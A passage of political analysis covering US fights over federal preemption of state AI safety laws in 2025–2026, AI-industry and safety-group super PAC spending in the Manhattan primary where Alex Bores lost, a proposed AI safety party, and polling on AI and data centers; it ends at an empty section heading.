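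In Republican states, the White House could apply pressure without going to court. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) names Utah and Florida as states where it pressured political allies directly. In Utah, it targeted a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, that would have required frontier developers to publish public safety and child protection plans. Axios reported in February 2026 that the White House had told a Republican leader in the Utah Senate that it opposed the bill outright and that amendments could not fix it. The legislature adjourned in March without passing the bill.

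Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year and leaves many bills unfinished, so Fiefia's bill might have failed even without the White House letter. But Fiefia, a Republican, was asking Republican colleagues to defy a Republican president, and the letter gave them an easy reason not to. Of these episodes, this is the one where federal pressure most likely killed a frontier safety bill.

The Florida episode is harder to interpret. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, wanted state protections for children and consumers and said publicly that an executive order could not stop a state from legislating. The state Senate passed a bill, but the House did not take it up. Its speaker, Daniel Perez, preferred to leave AI to the federal government. He had also been fighting with DeSantis over other issues for more than a year, so he had reasons unrelated to AI to frustrate the governor.

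MultiState also reports that the threat to withhold broadband money led Virginia's legislators to hold back on AI bills, even though the Commerce Department had not yet named any onerous laws. As with the threats that Chamon and Kaplan modeled, the administration got some of what it wanted without having to carry out the threat.

The order had little effect elsewhere. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from June, found that state legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, and that Republicans were among the sponsors. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act the same month Trump issued the order. In 2026 Illinois passed a frontier safety law almost unanimously. The law requires independent audits of whether developers follow their own safety policies, a requirement that California and New York had dropped. Its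 sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, was unconcerned about the order and described Illinois as "pretty independent."

The Associated Press reports that legislators had retreated from broad bills, such as those holding developers responsible for bias, to narrower ones. It links the retreat to governors who had vetoed or derailed the earlier bills because they seemed too hard on the industry. Newsom's veto of SB 1047, the obvious example, came more than a year before the order.

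The states that gave way also mattered less to frontier developers than the states that did not. A company that sells its models nationwide has to obey California's law whatever Utah does. Fiefia's bill would have added few duties for the largest developers, so its defeat saved them little money. The political benefit to accelerationists was larger, because a safety law in a very conservative state would have made it harder to portray such laws as a project of Democratic states.

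### The case for one standard, and the replies

Advocates of preemption argue that AI is a national product because developers train a model once and offer it everywhere, so any state can in effect impose its rules on the other 49. They also argue that complying with 50 different regimes would slow American companies in their competition with China. The White House framework calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update. It also says states should not punish developers when other people use their models illegally. But it would let states keep enforcing general child-protection laws, including those against AI-generated sexual images of children.

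Some safety advocates accept part of this. Bullock (2026), a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI who works on catastrophic risk, argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that only the federal government has the expertise, money and legal authority to supervise frontier developers properly. Bullock's example is Illinois, whose auditing law requires auditors to be competent but gives no agency explicit power to define competence. The companies choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors will be tempted to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke the licenses of bad ones.

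State officials reply that they act because Congress doesn't. After the 99–1 vote, Cantwell listed robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars as problems that states were already handling (Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). The Republicans who opposed the moratorium also saw it as an intrusion on states' rights. Safety groups add that because AI changes quickly, a ban on new state laws would matter more each year that Congress failed to update federal law.

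The number of state bills, the usual evidence of a patchwork, is misleading. MultiState points out that most of the hundreds of AI laws that states have enacted create study committees, set school guidelines or otherwise impose no requirements on AI companies. The frontier safety laws also hardly conflict. Bullock describes the transparency requirements in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical. Inconsistency is therefore a weak argument for overriding the laws that accelerationists and safety advocates fight over most. It is a stronger argument for overriding laws on automated decisions, where Colorado and other states have adopted different rules.

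### The Great American AI Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supported the 2025 moratorium, then spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor a preemption bill. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, appeared on June 4, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party.

Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, including risks from models they use only internally. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also create a system of independent audits and give $100 million a year to the Center for AI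 Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. Bullock found that the draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53, the California law it would displace.

In return, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would exempt laws that apply to businesses generally and laws on how people use AI once it is released. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards.

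It was unclear how many other state laws the draft would override. Bullock thought courts would look at what a law does and not only at how legislators phrase it. In National Meat Association v. Harris, the Supreme Court considered a federal law that kept states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California had instead banned the sale of certain meat, and the Court ruled that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, if a state forbade chatbots to discuss self-harm with children, and companies could comply only by training their models differently, a court might decide that the state was regulating development. Bullock expected the draft to override a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly many laws on children's use of chatbots.

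Bullock worried even more about laws that states had not yet written. California, New York and Illinois had meant their laws as a start, and legislators might pass stricter ones between 2027 and 2029 if the risks grew worse. The draft would have prevented them from doing so. Although Bullock called its federal rules the best yet proposed, he concluded that the draft as a whole would do more harm than good.

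Other safety advocates were harsher. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn minimum standards into a maximum. The group had begun running ads against preemption in Trahan's state that week. Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, denounced "any and all efforts" to preempt states. Anthropic wanted courts to read any preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in the states' favor.

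The sponsors made concessions in a revised version of the frontier provisions, which they introduced on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states only from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reports. It also expressly protects state laws on minors and on companies that use AI. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of responses from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction." Nathan Calvin of Encode called it a step in the right direction. Another group still wanted Congress to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

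The bill did not get out of committee. On November 19, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan published a summary of a new version with "floor preemption," which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but keep stricter ones.

### Lobbying and the advantage of the status quo

Accelerationists lost despite having plenty of money. Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill* reports what several organizations spent on federal lobbying in the last quarter of 2025, when Republicans were trying to add preemption to the defense bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce spent $17.96 million and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, spent $9.93 million. Both are vocal supporters of preemption. Meta spent $6.5 million, Amazon $4.59 million and Google $3.35 million, bringing the total for the five to about $42.3 million.

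AI safety groups are far smaller lobbies than the Chamber and the companies. But the gap on AI alone is narrower than the gap in totals, because they also lobby on taxes, trade and many other issues, while safety groups work on little besides AI.

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry, Marie Hojnacki and colleagues tested how much such an advantage usually matters. They drew organizations at random from federal lobbying records and asked each which issue it had worked on most recently, whereas earlier studies had often chosen famous disputes, which may be unusual. Their sample was 98 issues from 1999 to 2002. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, grouped the participants on each issue by the outcome they wanted, and followed what happened for up to four years.

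Policy did not change on about 60% of the issues, because blocking a proposal is easier than passing one and Congress has time for only a few. When policy did change, it usually changed a lot. The side with more money won only about half the time. Money can still matter, because existing policy already reflects what wealthy groups won in the past, so they often need only to defend it.

By this standard, the failure of preemption is unremarkable. Congress had introduced 145 AI bills and passed one when Legis1 counted in early 2026, so safety groups deserve less credit for the absence of a preemption statute than they might claim. The 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium is different, because the moratorium was already in a bill that was about to pass, and stopping it required action. The governors, attorneys general and Republican senators who objected did more to get it removed than the safety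 groups did, mostly for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk.

The study also helps explain why accelerationists did better in states like Utah, which had no frontier safety law. There, they only had to keep one from passing. But the status quo changes whenever a state passes a law. California's legislators would now have to pass a new law to repeal SB 53, and each year a preemption bill has to overcome the defenders of more state laws.

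The study's findings don't guarantee that safety advocates will succeed either, because policy changed on about 40% of the issues within four years, and Congress has been arguing about preemption for less than two years.

### What the losing side gained

The successive proposals moved steadily away from what accelerationists wanted, though they might still have gained by asking for so much at the start. Three years of preemption with audits could look moderate compared with the earlier proposal for a ten-year ban on state AI laws with no federal rules.

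| Date | Attempt | State laws affected | Federal rules in return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Budget bill | Most AI laws, for ten years | None | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Nov.–Dec. 2025 | Defense bill | A broad moratorium, without an agreed text | None agreed | Congress left it out |
| Dec. 2025 | Executive order | None directly | None | Agencies carried out part of it |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Laws that regulate development or unduly burden AI | A "minimally burdensome" standard | Congress did not enact it |
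| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Laws on AI development, for three years | Safety plans, audits, incident reports | Sponsors revised it |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New duties for developers in three areas | Similar, with stronger audits | Stayed in committee |
| Nov. 2026 | Trahan's revision | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Similar | Trahan published a summary |

There is some evidence that the repeated attempts at preemption affected bargaining in June. Trahan had favored strong oversight but accepted broad preemption, which suggests that the attempts had made it an expected condition of any federal law. But Trahan gave another reason for supporting the bill, Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had unprecedented hacking abilities. The announcement also changed the attitude of the administration, which in June set up voluntary reviews of frontier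 models and then used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw a related model. After that, it was easier for Obernolte to persuade Republicans to accept federal safety rules and for Trahan to justify a compromise to Democrats. Trahan's concession also lasted only a few months. If stricter state laws survive, as in Trahan's latest version, companies would still face the differing state rules that accelerationists set out to end.

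The campaign's results are therefore mostly outside Congress: a bill stopped in Utah, hesitation in Virginia, perhaps a faster retreat in Colorado, and a Justice Department task force that can keep suing. As Jung points out, litigation is a slow substitute for a statute because each suit can challenge only one law, and the department must prove that law illegal.

From January 2027, accelerationists will mostly be defending existing federal policy. Democrats will control Congress but will be far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation. He could not get Congress to preempt state laws, but he can still veto a federal safety law that leaves them in place.

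## The 2026 Manhattan primary and the defeat of Alex Bores

While Republicans in Congress were trying to override state AI laws, Leading the Future set out to defeat Alex Bores, the assemblyman who was the lead sponsor of New York's AI law, the RAISE Act. Bores was running for an open seat in Congress and lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, with about 35% of the vote. Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, won with about 39%. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to regulate AI if elected to Congress.

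### The candidates and the ads

New York's 12th congressional district covers the middle of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the primary effectively decides who represents it. Representative Jerry Nadler announced in September 2025 that he would retire. Lasher had worked for Nadler, for Governor Kathy Hochul and for Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor, and all three endorsed him. Bores, who entered the race in October, had the backing of the state's main labor federation and teachers' union, as well as Carolyn Maloney, who used to represent much of the area in Congress. The other well-known candidates were Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican who wanted to impeach President Trump. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who lives in the district, endorsed nobody.

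On November 17, Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025) quotes its leaders accusing him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country in AI. Bores, a former computer engineer, replied that if the industry was scared of regulators who understood its business, "they are telling on themselves," according to Common Dreams. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which favors regulation, congratulated him the same day and said the attacks would strengthen his reputation on AI safety.

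Leading the Future's first ad, in December, cost $120,000, according to The Verge Today. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* reports that an early ad warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation." This argument about AI policy was unlikely to move many Manhattan Democrats. Later flyers attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data analytics company that many on the left dislike for its work on immigration enforcement. Bores said he had quit because of that work. Joe Lonsdale, one of the group's donors, co-founded Palantir. As Fairshake had done for crypto, the group ended up using an issue that voters cared about more than its own.

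Bores told voters that choosing one of his opponents meant choosing unregulated AI. Lasher and Schlossberg answered that Bores would owe his seat to the AI and crypto donors who were helping him. At a fundraiser, Lasher called himself the one candidate "not backed by any of the big AI companies," according to *The AI Safety War in My Back Yard*, an opinion piece in Dollars & Sense by the fundraiser's host.

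### Why the spending totals differ

Journalists agree that Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million against Bores. Their figures for the money supporting him range from $13 million to $19 million, mostly because they count different groups. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives about $13 million for the Public First network alone. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* gives about $18 million, which includes a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives $19 million. In October, Sledge found that the Public First and Leading the Future networks together had spent $21.3 million for and against Bores, which fits the lowest estimate of his support, $13 million, plus the $8 million against him.

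Some reports also came out before the last ads had run. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported $7.6 million spent against Bores and just over $10 million spent for him as of six days before the vote.

It is misleading to call this a fight between Anthropic and OpenAI, since neither company paid for the ads itself.

A super PAC that Bloomberg funded spent $10 million promoting Lasher, more than Leading the Future spent attacking Bores, but Bloomberg's money gets less attention. Together these groups spent $31 million to $37 million, or roughly $290 to $340 for each of the 107,890 votes.

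### What the polls showed

| Poll dates, 2026 | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 4–9 | 9% | 8% | 23% | 16% |
| February 22–25 | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| February 25–March 2 | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% |
| February 26–27 | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| March 9–13 | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% |
| April 16–22 | 19% | 28% | 20% | 9% |
| May 6–9 | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% |
| May 11–15 | 20% | 16% | 17% | 9% |
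| May 12–14 | 26% | 23% | 14% | 17% |
| May 16–17 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% |
| Result, June 23 | 35% | 39% | 11% | 6% |

The polls were small and often disagreed. At the end of February, Public Policy Polling (2026) had Bores in first place with 20%, while GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026) had him tied for third with 11%. GQR used its result to promote Conway's chances. Public First Action gave Public Policy Polling's numbers to Transformer as evidence that nearly $2 million of attack ads had failed (*Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*).

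The last poll in the table is more useful because a television station sponsored it rather than a campaign. Emerson College Polling's *New York City 2026 Congressional Polling* found Lasher ahead by two points, well within the margin of error, with 32% undecided. Over the next five weeks, which included the heaviest advertising, Lasher gained about 17 points and Bores about 15, so neither pulled far ahead.

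### Did Lasher adopt Bores's position?

In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Rogelberg writes that Lasher then pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation as Bores. The dates suggest that Lasher already held this position, although the pledge makes it look as if he adopted it from Bores.

LegiPlex's *Micah Lasher Authored & Sponsored Legislation* lists Lasher as a co-sponsor of the Assembly version of the RAISE Act, which Bores introduced in March 2025. The last action it records on the bill is dated June 12, 2025. Legislators normally sign on before the final vote, so Lasher almost certainly supported the bill before Leading the Future existed, before Nadler retired and before Bores ran for Congress.

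Lasher may have been stricter than Bores on everyday uses of AI. According to *Dollars & Sense*, Bores was often the only Democrat to vote against Lasher's bills, which included limits on how banks use AI in lending and how employers use it in hiring. Bores mostly objected that the bills were too broad. The article's writer had raised money for Lasher, and so had a reason to pick votes that embarrassed Bores. But when a reporter asked Bores during the campaign, he could not name a policy disagreement with Lasher.

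The campaign may have changed how much Lasher talked about AI, and he will now face some pressure to keep his promise. He also supports a moratorium on new data centers, but the RAISE Act doesn't cover them, so he may not have taken that position from Bores. Better evidence that Lasher adopted Bores's positions would be a frontier safety measure that he had declined to support until Bores campaigned on it.

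Bores therefore influenced Lasher's position mainly as a legislator. He had written a bill that dozens of colleagues could sign, which made it likely that another Democrat in the race would already have publicly backed it. Nearly three-quarters of the primary's voters chose one of the two RAISE sponsors, though many surely had other reasons.

### Did the attacks raise Bores from single digits?

In Axios's *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind California's safety bills, said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin said the backlash then "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat."

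Calvin is right about the margin, which was 4,303 votes. Bores's starting point is harder to check, because the earliest poll in the table dates from February, more than two months after the group named him as its target. He was at 9% then, so the attacks had not yet helped him much, if at all. Lasher rose even more, from 8% to 39%, without any such attacks. In a crowded primary, the leading candidates gain as voters start paying attention and weaker candidates fade, so Bores would probably have risen above single digits anyway.

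The attacks probably made him better known. In a March poll, Hart Research Associates (2026) found that 46% of voters didn't know Bores's name or weren't sure about him, compared with 57% for Lasher. Bores was better known partly because more voters disliked him, with 17% feeling negatively about him and 6% about Lasher. The same share, 37%, felt positively about each man.

The attacks also brought him money. When *Transformer* reported on the race in March, Public First's side had spent about $600,000 on him, less than a third of what Leading the Future had spent against him. By June, Public First's side had spent far more than its rival. Public First had started its network to counter Leading the Future, and it would have had much less reason to spend $13 million on one assemblyman if nobody had attacked him. This is the best argument for Calvin's claim, but by that argument the attacks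 helped him more through the spending they prompted than through any sympathy the ads created among voters.

A poll taken before November 17 and repeated by the same firm after each wave of ads would help settle the matter. It would be even better if one of the campaigns had left some randomly chosen households off its mailing lists, because researchers could then compare their votes or opinions with those of households that got the flyers.

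### Did AI money beat him?

*City & State* listed OpenAI among the night's winners, and NOTUS called the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. But when Axios asked about Bores's defeat, Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who wanted national rules "with strong and smart guardrails." Calvin took this restraint as a sign that the group knew it had not caused the loss. The group may also have held back because boasting about a victory funded by AI money could have annoyed voters elsewhere.

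The race was close enough that the attacks could have decided it. Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead. Leading the Future's spending came to about $3,700 for each of those votes, and ads probably matter more in primaries than in general elections.

But without the attacks, Bores would also have had much less money. He would still have faced Bloomberg's $10 million and a rival backed by the governor and the retiring congressman. Leading the Future's ads may have lost Bores votes even while its involvement in the race helped him overall.

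Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. He inherited Nadler's base on the Upper West Side and did unexpectedly well on the Upper East Side, which Bores represented in the Assembly. In a poll for AARP, an organization for older Americans, Lasher led 32% to 21% among likely voters aged 50 and over, who vote most reliably in primaries. Rogelberg writes that observers expected Lasher to win, although some local commentators had thought Bores was the favorite.

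The money supporting Bores may also have hurt him. Lasher, unlike Bores, could present himself as independent of both AI camps. Nobody has published the evidence needed to separate these effects, such as a survey asking voters which ads they saw and whether they knew who paid for them. The spending totals alone count against the simplest version of the claim, because AI donors spent much more to elect Bores than to defeat him.

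### Does the fight deter other legislators?

Bores warned during the campaign that the spending would discourage others from trying to regulate AI. In his concession speech, he said that some of the world's most powerful people had "decided they wanted to make me an example in this race." Leading the Future gave a different reason for opposing him, saying that Congress should take the lead on AI.

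Outside observers mostly agree that both networks were sending politicians a message. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted politicians to know it would target them if they pushed for regulation without the industry's input, and that Public First wanted them to know it would help them. Molly White, a researcher who criticizes the technology industry, told NPR that the winning side would use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates."

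After this race, a legislator facing the kind of threat that Chamon and Kaplan modeled could expect an attack of about $8 million, national attention and at least $13 million in help. That does little to deter someone who wants to pass a safety bill and win higher office. The threat may do more to deter a legislator in an obscure race, whom Public First might not help. Kovacevich doubts that both networks will fight over one seat like this again.

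Some politicians were not deterred. Doug Fiefia, the Republican whose safety bill the White House had opposed, won his Utah Senate primary on the same day as the Manhattan primary. He had campaigned against AI super PACs and promised to keep working on the issue. But he faced nothing close to $8 million in attack ads, so his victory doesn't show that a candidate can easily win despite them.

Leading the Future became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general elections, and suggests that the Manhattan race led the industry to keep a lower profile. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans they supported still lost in November. A group that avoids close races and often loses will find it harder to intimidate politicians.

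Deterrence could still be happening unnoticed. Researchers could test for it by comparing legislators who plan to run for Congress with similar colleagues who don't. If those planning to run became less willing to sponsor frontier safety bills after November 2025, the threat probably worked. Interviewing staff about dropped bills would also help.

### Leicht's criticism of the safety movement

The writer Anton Leicht, in *The Flood*, thinks the fight had a different effect: AI money tends to make any race it enters about AI, which scares politicians away from the subject. He says congressional leaders have been encouraging members not to take a stand on it. That would hurt safety advocates more than accelerationists, who often need only inaction.

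Leicht calls the safety movement "overcommitted to this one bet," referring to a strategy that extended beyond the Manhattan race. The main safety groups had allied with labor unions, child safety groups and populists to stop preemption, and were counting on getting a better federal law later. Leicht argues that donors had few credible groups to choose from, so their money went to the same strategy and the same candidates, which also gave opponents a single target. He considers the $19 million spent on Bores an example of how little concentrated spending achieves once it provokes a response. He wants many separate groups that can appeal to different kinds of politicians.

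He also gives the other side's defense that Public First had to respond. If Leading the Future had beaten Bores unopposed, it might have gained the reputation that Fairshake got from Katie Porter's defeat. This defense is persuasive for some of the spending but less so for all of it, because a few million dollars would have been enough to show that safety advocates would defend their allies.

Leicht's remedy also has a drawback. If several safety groups made different demands, legislators could more easily choose the weakest one and say they had satisfied the movement. Many people would now be calling the same spending a good investment if a few thousand votes had gone the other way.

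### What small parties achieve when they lose

In a 2005 paper, the political scientist Bonnie Meguid studied a similar question about green and radical right parties in 17 Western European countries from 1970 to 2000. An established party can ignore a small rival's issue, take up the rival's position, or oppose it. Meguid argued that taking up the position tends to reduce the small party's vote, because voters who care about the issue no longer need the small party. Open opposition can increase its vote by drawing attention to the issue and confirming which party stands for it.

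Meguid's argument fits the Manhattan race fairly well. Leading the Future's opposition made Bores the best-known politician on AI safety, and Lasher limited the damage to himself because he agreed with Bores. The parallel is loose, since Meguid studied competition between parties, while Lasher and Bores belonged to the same party.

Tarik Abou-Chadi's 2016 study of 16 Western European countries between 1980 and 2011 found that established parties put more emphasis on anti-immigrant positions after the radical right did well, but less emphasis on the environment after green parties did well. Abou-Chadi argues that voters already associated the environment with the greens, so established parties would only have helped the greens by talking about it. If a movement makes AI safety its own issue, larger parties may therefore talk about it less, much as Leicht fears.

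### The proposal for an AI safety party

Two months before Leading the Future chose its first target, *The Case for An AI Safety Political Party in the US* (Kuperman, 2025) proposed that advocates start their own party. Kuperman did not expect the party to win, but he thought it could make AI safety more salient and push the main parties to adopt its policies, and he cited several precedents.

One precedent is Ross Perot, the businessman who won about 19% of the vote for president in 1992 and later founded the Reform Party. Kuperman cites the political scientists Ronald Rapoport and Walter Stone, who concluded that the Republican Party changed its platform to attract Perot's voters and that many of his supporters then joined it. Another precedent is the US Green Party. Its candidate Jill Stein proposed a "Green New Deal" in 2012, and Democrats in Congress used the same name for a plan in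 2019. Kuperman also cites research that found Democratic platforms became more environmentalist where Greens ran in competitive races. He acknowledges that this evidence isn't conclusive.

Perot's case is much stronger than the Greens' because whichever party adopted his issues could win over millions of voters. Stein never won much more than 1% of the vote, and environmentalists had been working inside the Democratic Party for decades. An AI safety party would probably start with a vote share closer to Stein's than to Perot's.

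Kuperman estimates that winning 5% of the presidential vote in 2028 would cost about $90 million if the party was as efficient as the average campaign, and about $20 million if it was as efficient as Stein's in 2024. Both estimates multiply the average cost of a percentage point by five, but the first point is probably the cheapest, since it comes from people who already dislike both parties. No third-party candidate in his data from 2004 to 2024 got more than 3.3%.

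The main objection is that such a party would split the vote of people who support safety rules. Suppose a Democrat who supports those rules would beat a Republican who opposes them 51% to 49%. If a safety party wins 5%, taking four points from the Democrat and one from the Republican, the Republican wins 48% to 47%, and the party's supporters have helped elect the candidate they liked least.

Kuperman replies that the party could use this danger to bargain. In a close election, it could demand concessions from the Democrat and then withdraw from swing states or endorse the Democrat. He points to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who left the 2024 presidential race polling at about 5%, endorsed Trump and later became health secretary. But the Democrat has little reason to concede anything if the party would withdraw regardless. To have much leverage, the party must convince the Democrat that it might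 let the Republican win, which many of its supporters would not forgive.

Readers raised other problems. Seth Herd worried that if one party embraced AI safety, the other would come to oppose it, as happened with the environment. A commenter on *The case for a pro AI safety political party in the US* argued, much like Downs, that if enough voters cared about AI to sustain a new party, an existing party would already have good reason to take up the issue.

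Running in a primary, as Bores did, avoids most of the risk of splitting the vote, because the losing faction can still support the party's nominee in the general election. The risk was even smaller in Manhattan, since the two leading candidates had sponsored the same AI bill.

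## Public opinion and the votes against data centers

An AI safety party, or a candidate like Bores, can pressure other politicians only if enough voters care about AI. In polls, most Americans say they worry about AI and want the government to regulate it, but far fewer choose a candidate for that reason. Data centers were probably the AI issue that influenced voters most in 2026, and they have little to do with the catastrophes that safety advocates fear.

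### What Americans think about AI

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults in June 2025 how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In the same survey, 57% rated AI's risks to society as high, and 25% rated its benefits to society as high.

Support for regulation is broader still, but it falls when the question includes a tradeoff. In the spring of 2025, Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. In that survey, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. When asked to choose between keeping safety rules even if AI developed more slowly and developing AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules, 80% chose to keep the rules. That is 17 points lower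 but still a very large majority, and the sponsor had no obvious reason to want that result.

Polls about superintelligence are harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, surveyed 2,000 adults in the fall of 2025 and reported that 64% thought developers should never build superhuman AI, or should not build it until it was proven safe and controllable. That figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would allow superintelligence once scientists knew how to control it, so it is fair evidence of support for waiting but not for a permanent ban.

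In September 2026, Politico asked more than 2,000 adults what they would do if they were developing AI and began to see signs that it could destroy humanity. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI* that 62% said they would stop and 38% said they would continue. Fifty-five percent of Republicans and 66% of Democrats said they would stop.

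More than a third would carry on, perhaps because people who chose to stop also had to "hope that other labs see the same signs," which reminded them that a rival might go ahead anyway. The poll doesn't support Wilkins's conclusion that a presidential candidate who opposed AI would crush one who supported it. It asked what people would do as developers, not which law they wanted or whether they would vote for a candidate they otherwise disliked to get it.

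Opinion on data centers is more consistent from poll to poll. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a May 2026 Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community. University of Massachusetts researchers report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that 65% of the 1,000 adults they surveyed in August were opposed, about one in nine were in favor, and roughly a quarter took neither side. Opposition was 76% among Democrats, 67% among independents and 52% among Republicans.

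All of these questions were about construction near the respondent's home. Someone can oppose a data center nearby and still be happy to use AI that runs in one elsewhere.

### How much AI weighed on people's votes

Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters. Yet in NBC's November 2026 exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Results from other surveys differ just as sharply, mostly because pollsters asked different questions.

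| Survey | What it asked | Result for AI or data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | How important is each of 39 issues? | 29th |
| NBC News, October 2026 | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote? | 1%, the lowest of the options |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | How much of a factor were AI and data centers? | 56% crucial or major |

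The first three questions made respondents choose among issues, while the exit poll let voters call any number of issues major. A voter worried about prices, health care, immigration and a nearby data center could call all four major and be counted in the 56%. If asked in October for the single most important issue, the same voter would probably have said prices.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue. This is weak confirmation because the two reports probably draw on the same interviews, as the networks have long shared one exit poll.

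Several concerns clearly ranked higher. Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, asked 3,000 midterm voters to choose the five issues that most affected their vote for Congress. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) reports that 60% chose inflation and the cost of living. Jobs and the economy came next (39%), followed by health care (34%), Social Security and Medicare (33%), corruption in government (33%), and immigration (30%). A pre-election AP-NORC survey also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026).

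But these concerns overlap with concerns about data centers. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that voters' main complaint about data centers is that they might raise electricity prices. A voter angry about a power bill might blame a data center and still tell a pollster that the issue was the cost of living. The 3% and 1% figures would exclude that voter. The 56% figure overstates the effect of data centers on the vote, since many of those people would have voted the same way regardless.

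CBS's results show that opinion and votes can diverge widely. Most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican firm Cygnal, described a similar gap in Mills (2026), *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, but when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

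The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of how much 3% matters. Suppose 3% of a district's 100,000 voters choose a candidate entirely because of data centers, and they oppose data centers by 70 to 30, about the national split. A candidate who opposes data centers while the rival supports them then gains 600 votes from the rival, which changes the margin by 1.2 percentage points. That would decide only a close race. If both candidates oppose data centers, neither gains votes from the issue.

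According to Reason, Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. The magazine suggests that so many Republicans had also turned against data centers that Democrats could no longer stand out by opposing them. Another explanation may be that candidates in difficult races were more likely to try the issue. Neither explanation supports the claim that the ads worked well.

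The evidence on the other side is no better. Hart Research found a 21-point Democratic advantage on data centers among battleground voters, but an environmental advocacy group, Climate Power, published the result (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)). Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the election had records favorable to AI. Republicans in Congress support data centers much more than Democrats do, so any heavy Republican losses would have removed many of the industry's supporters.

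### How data centers became a political issue

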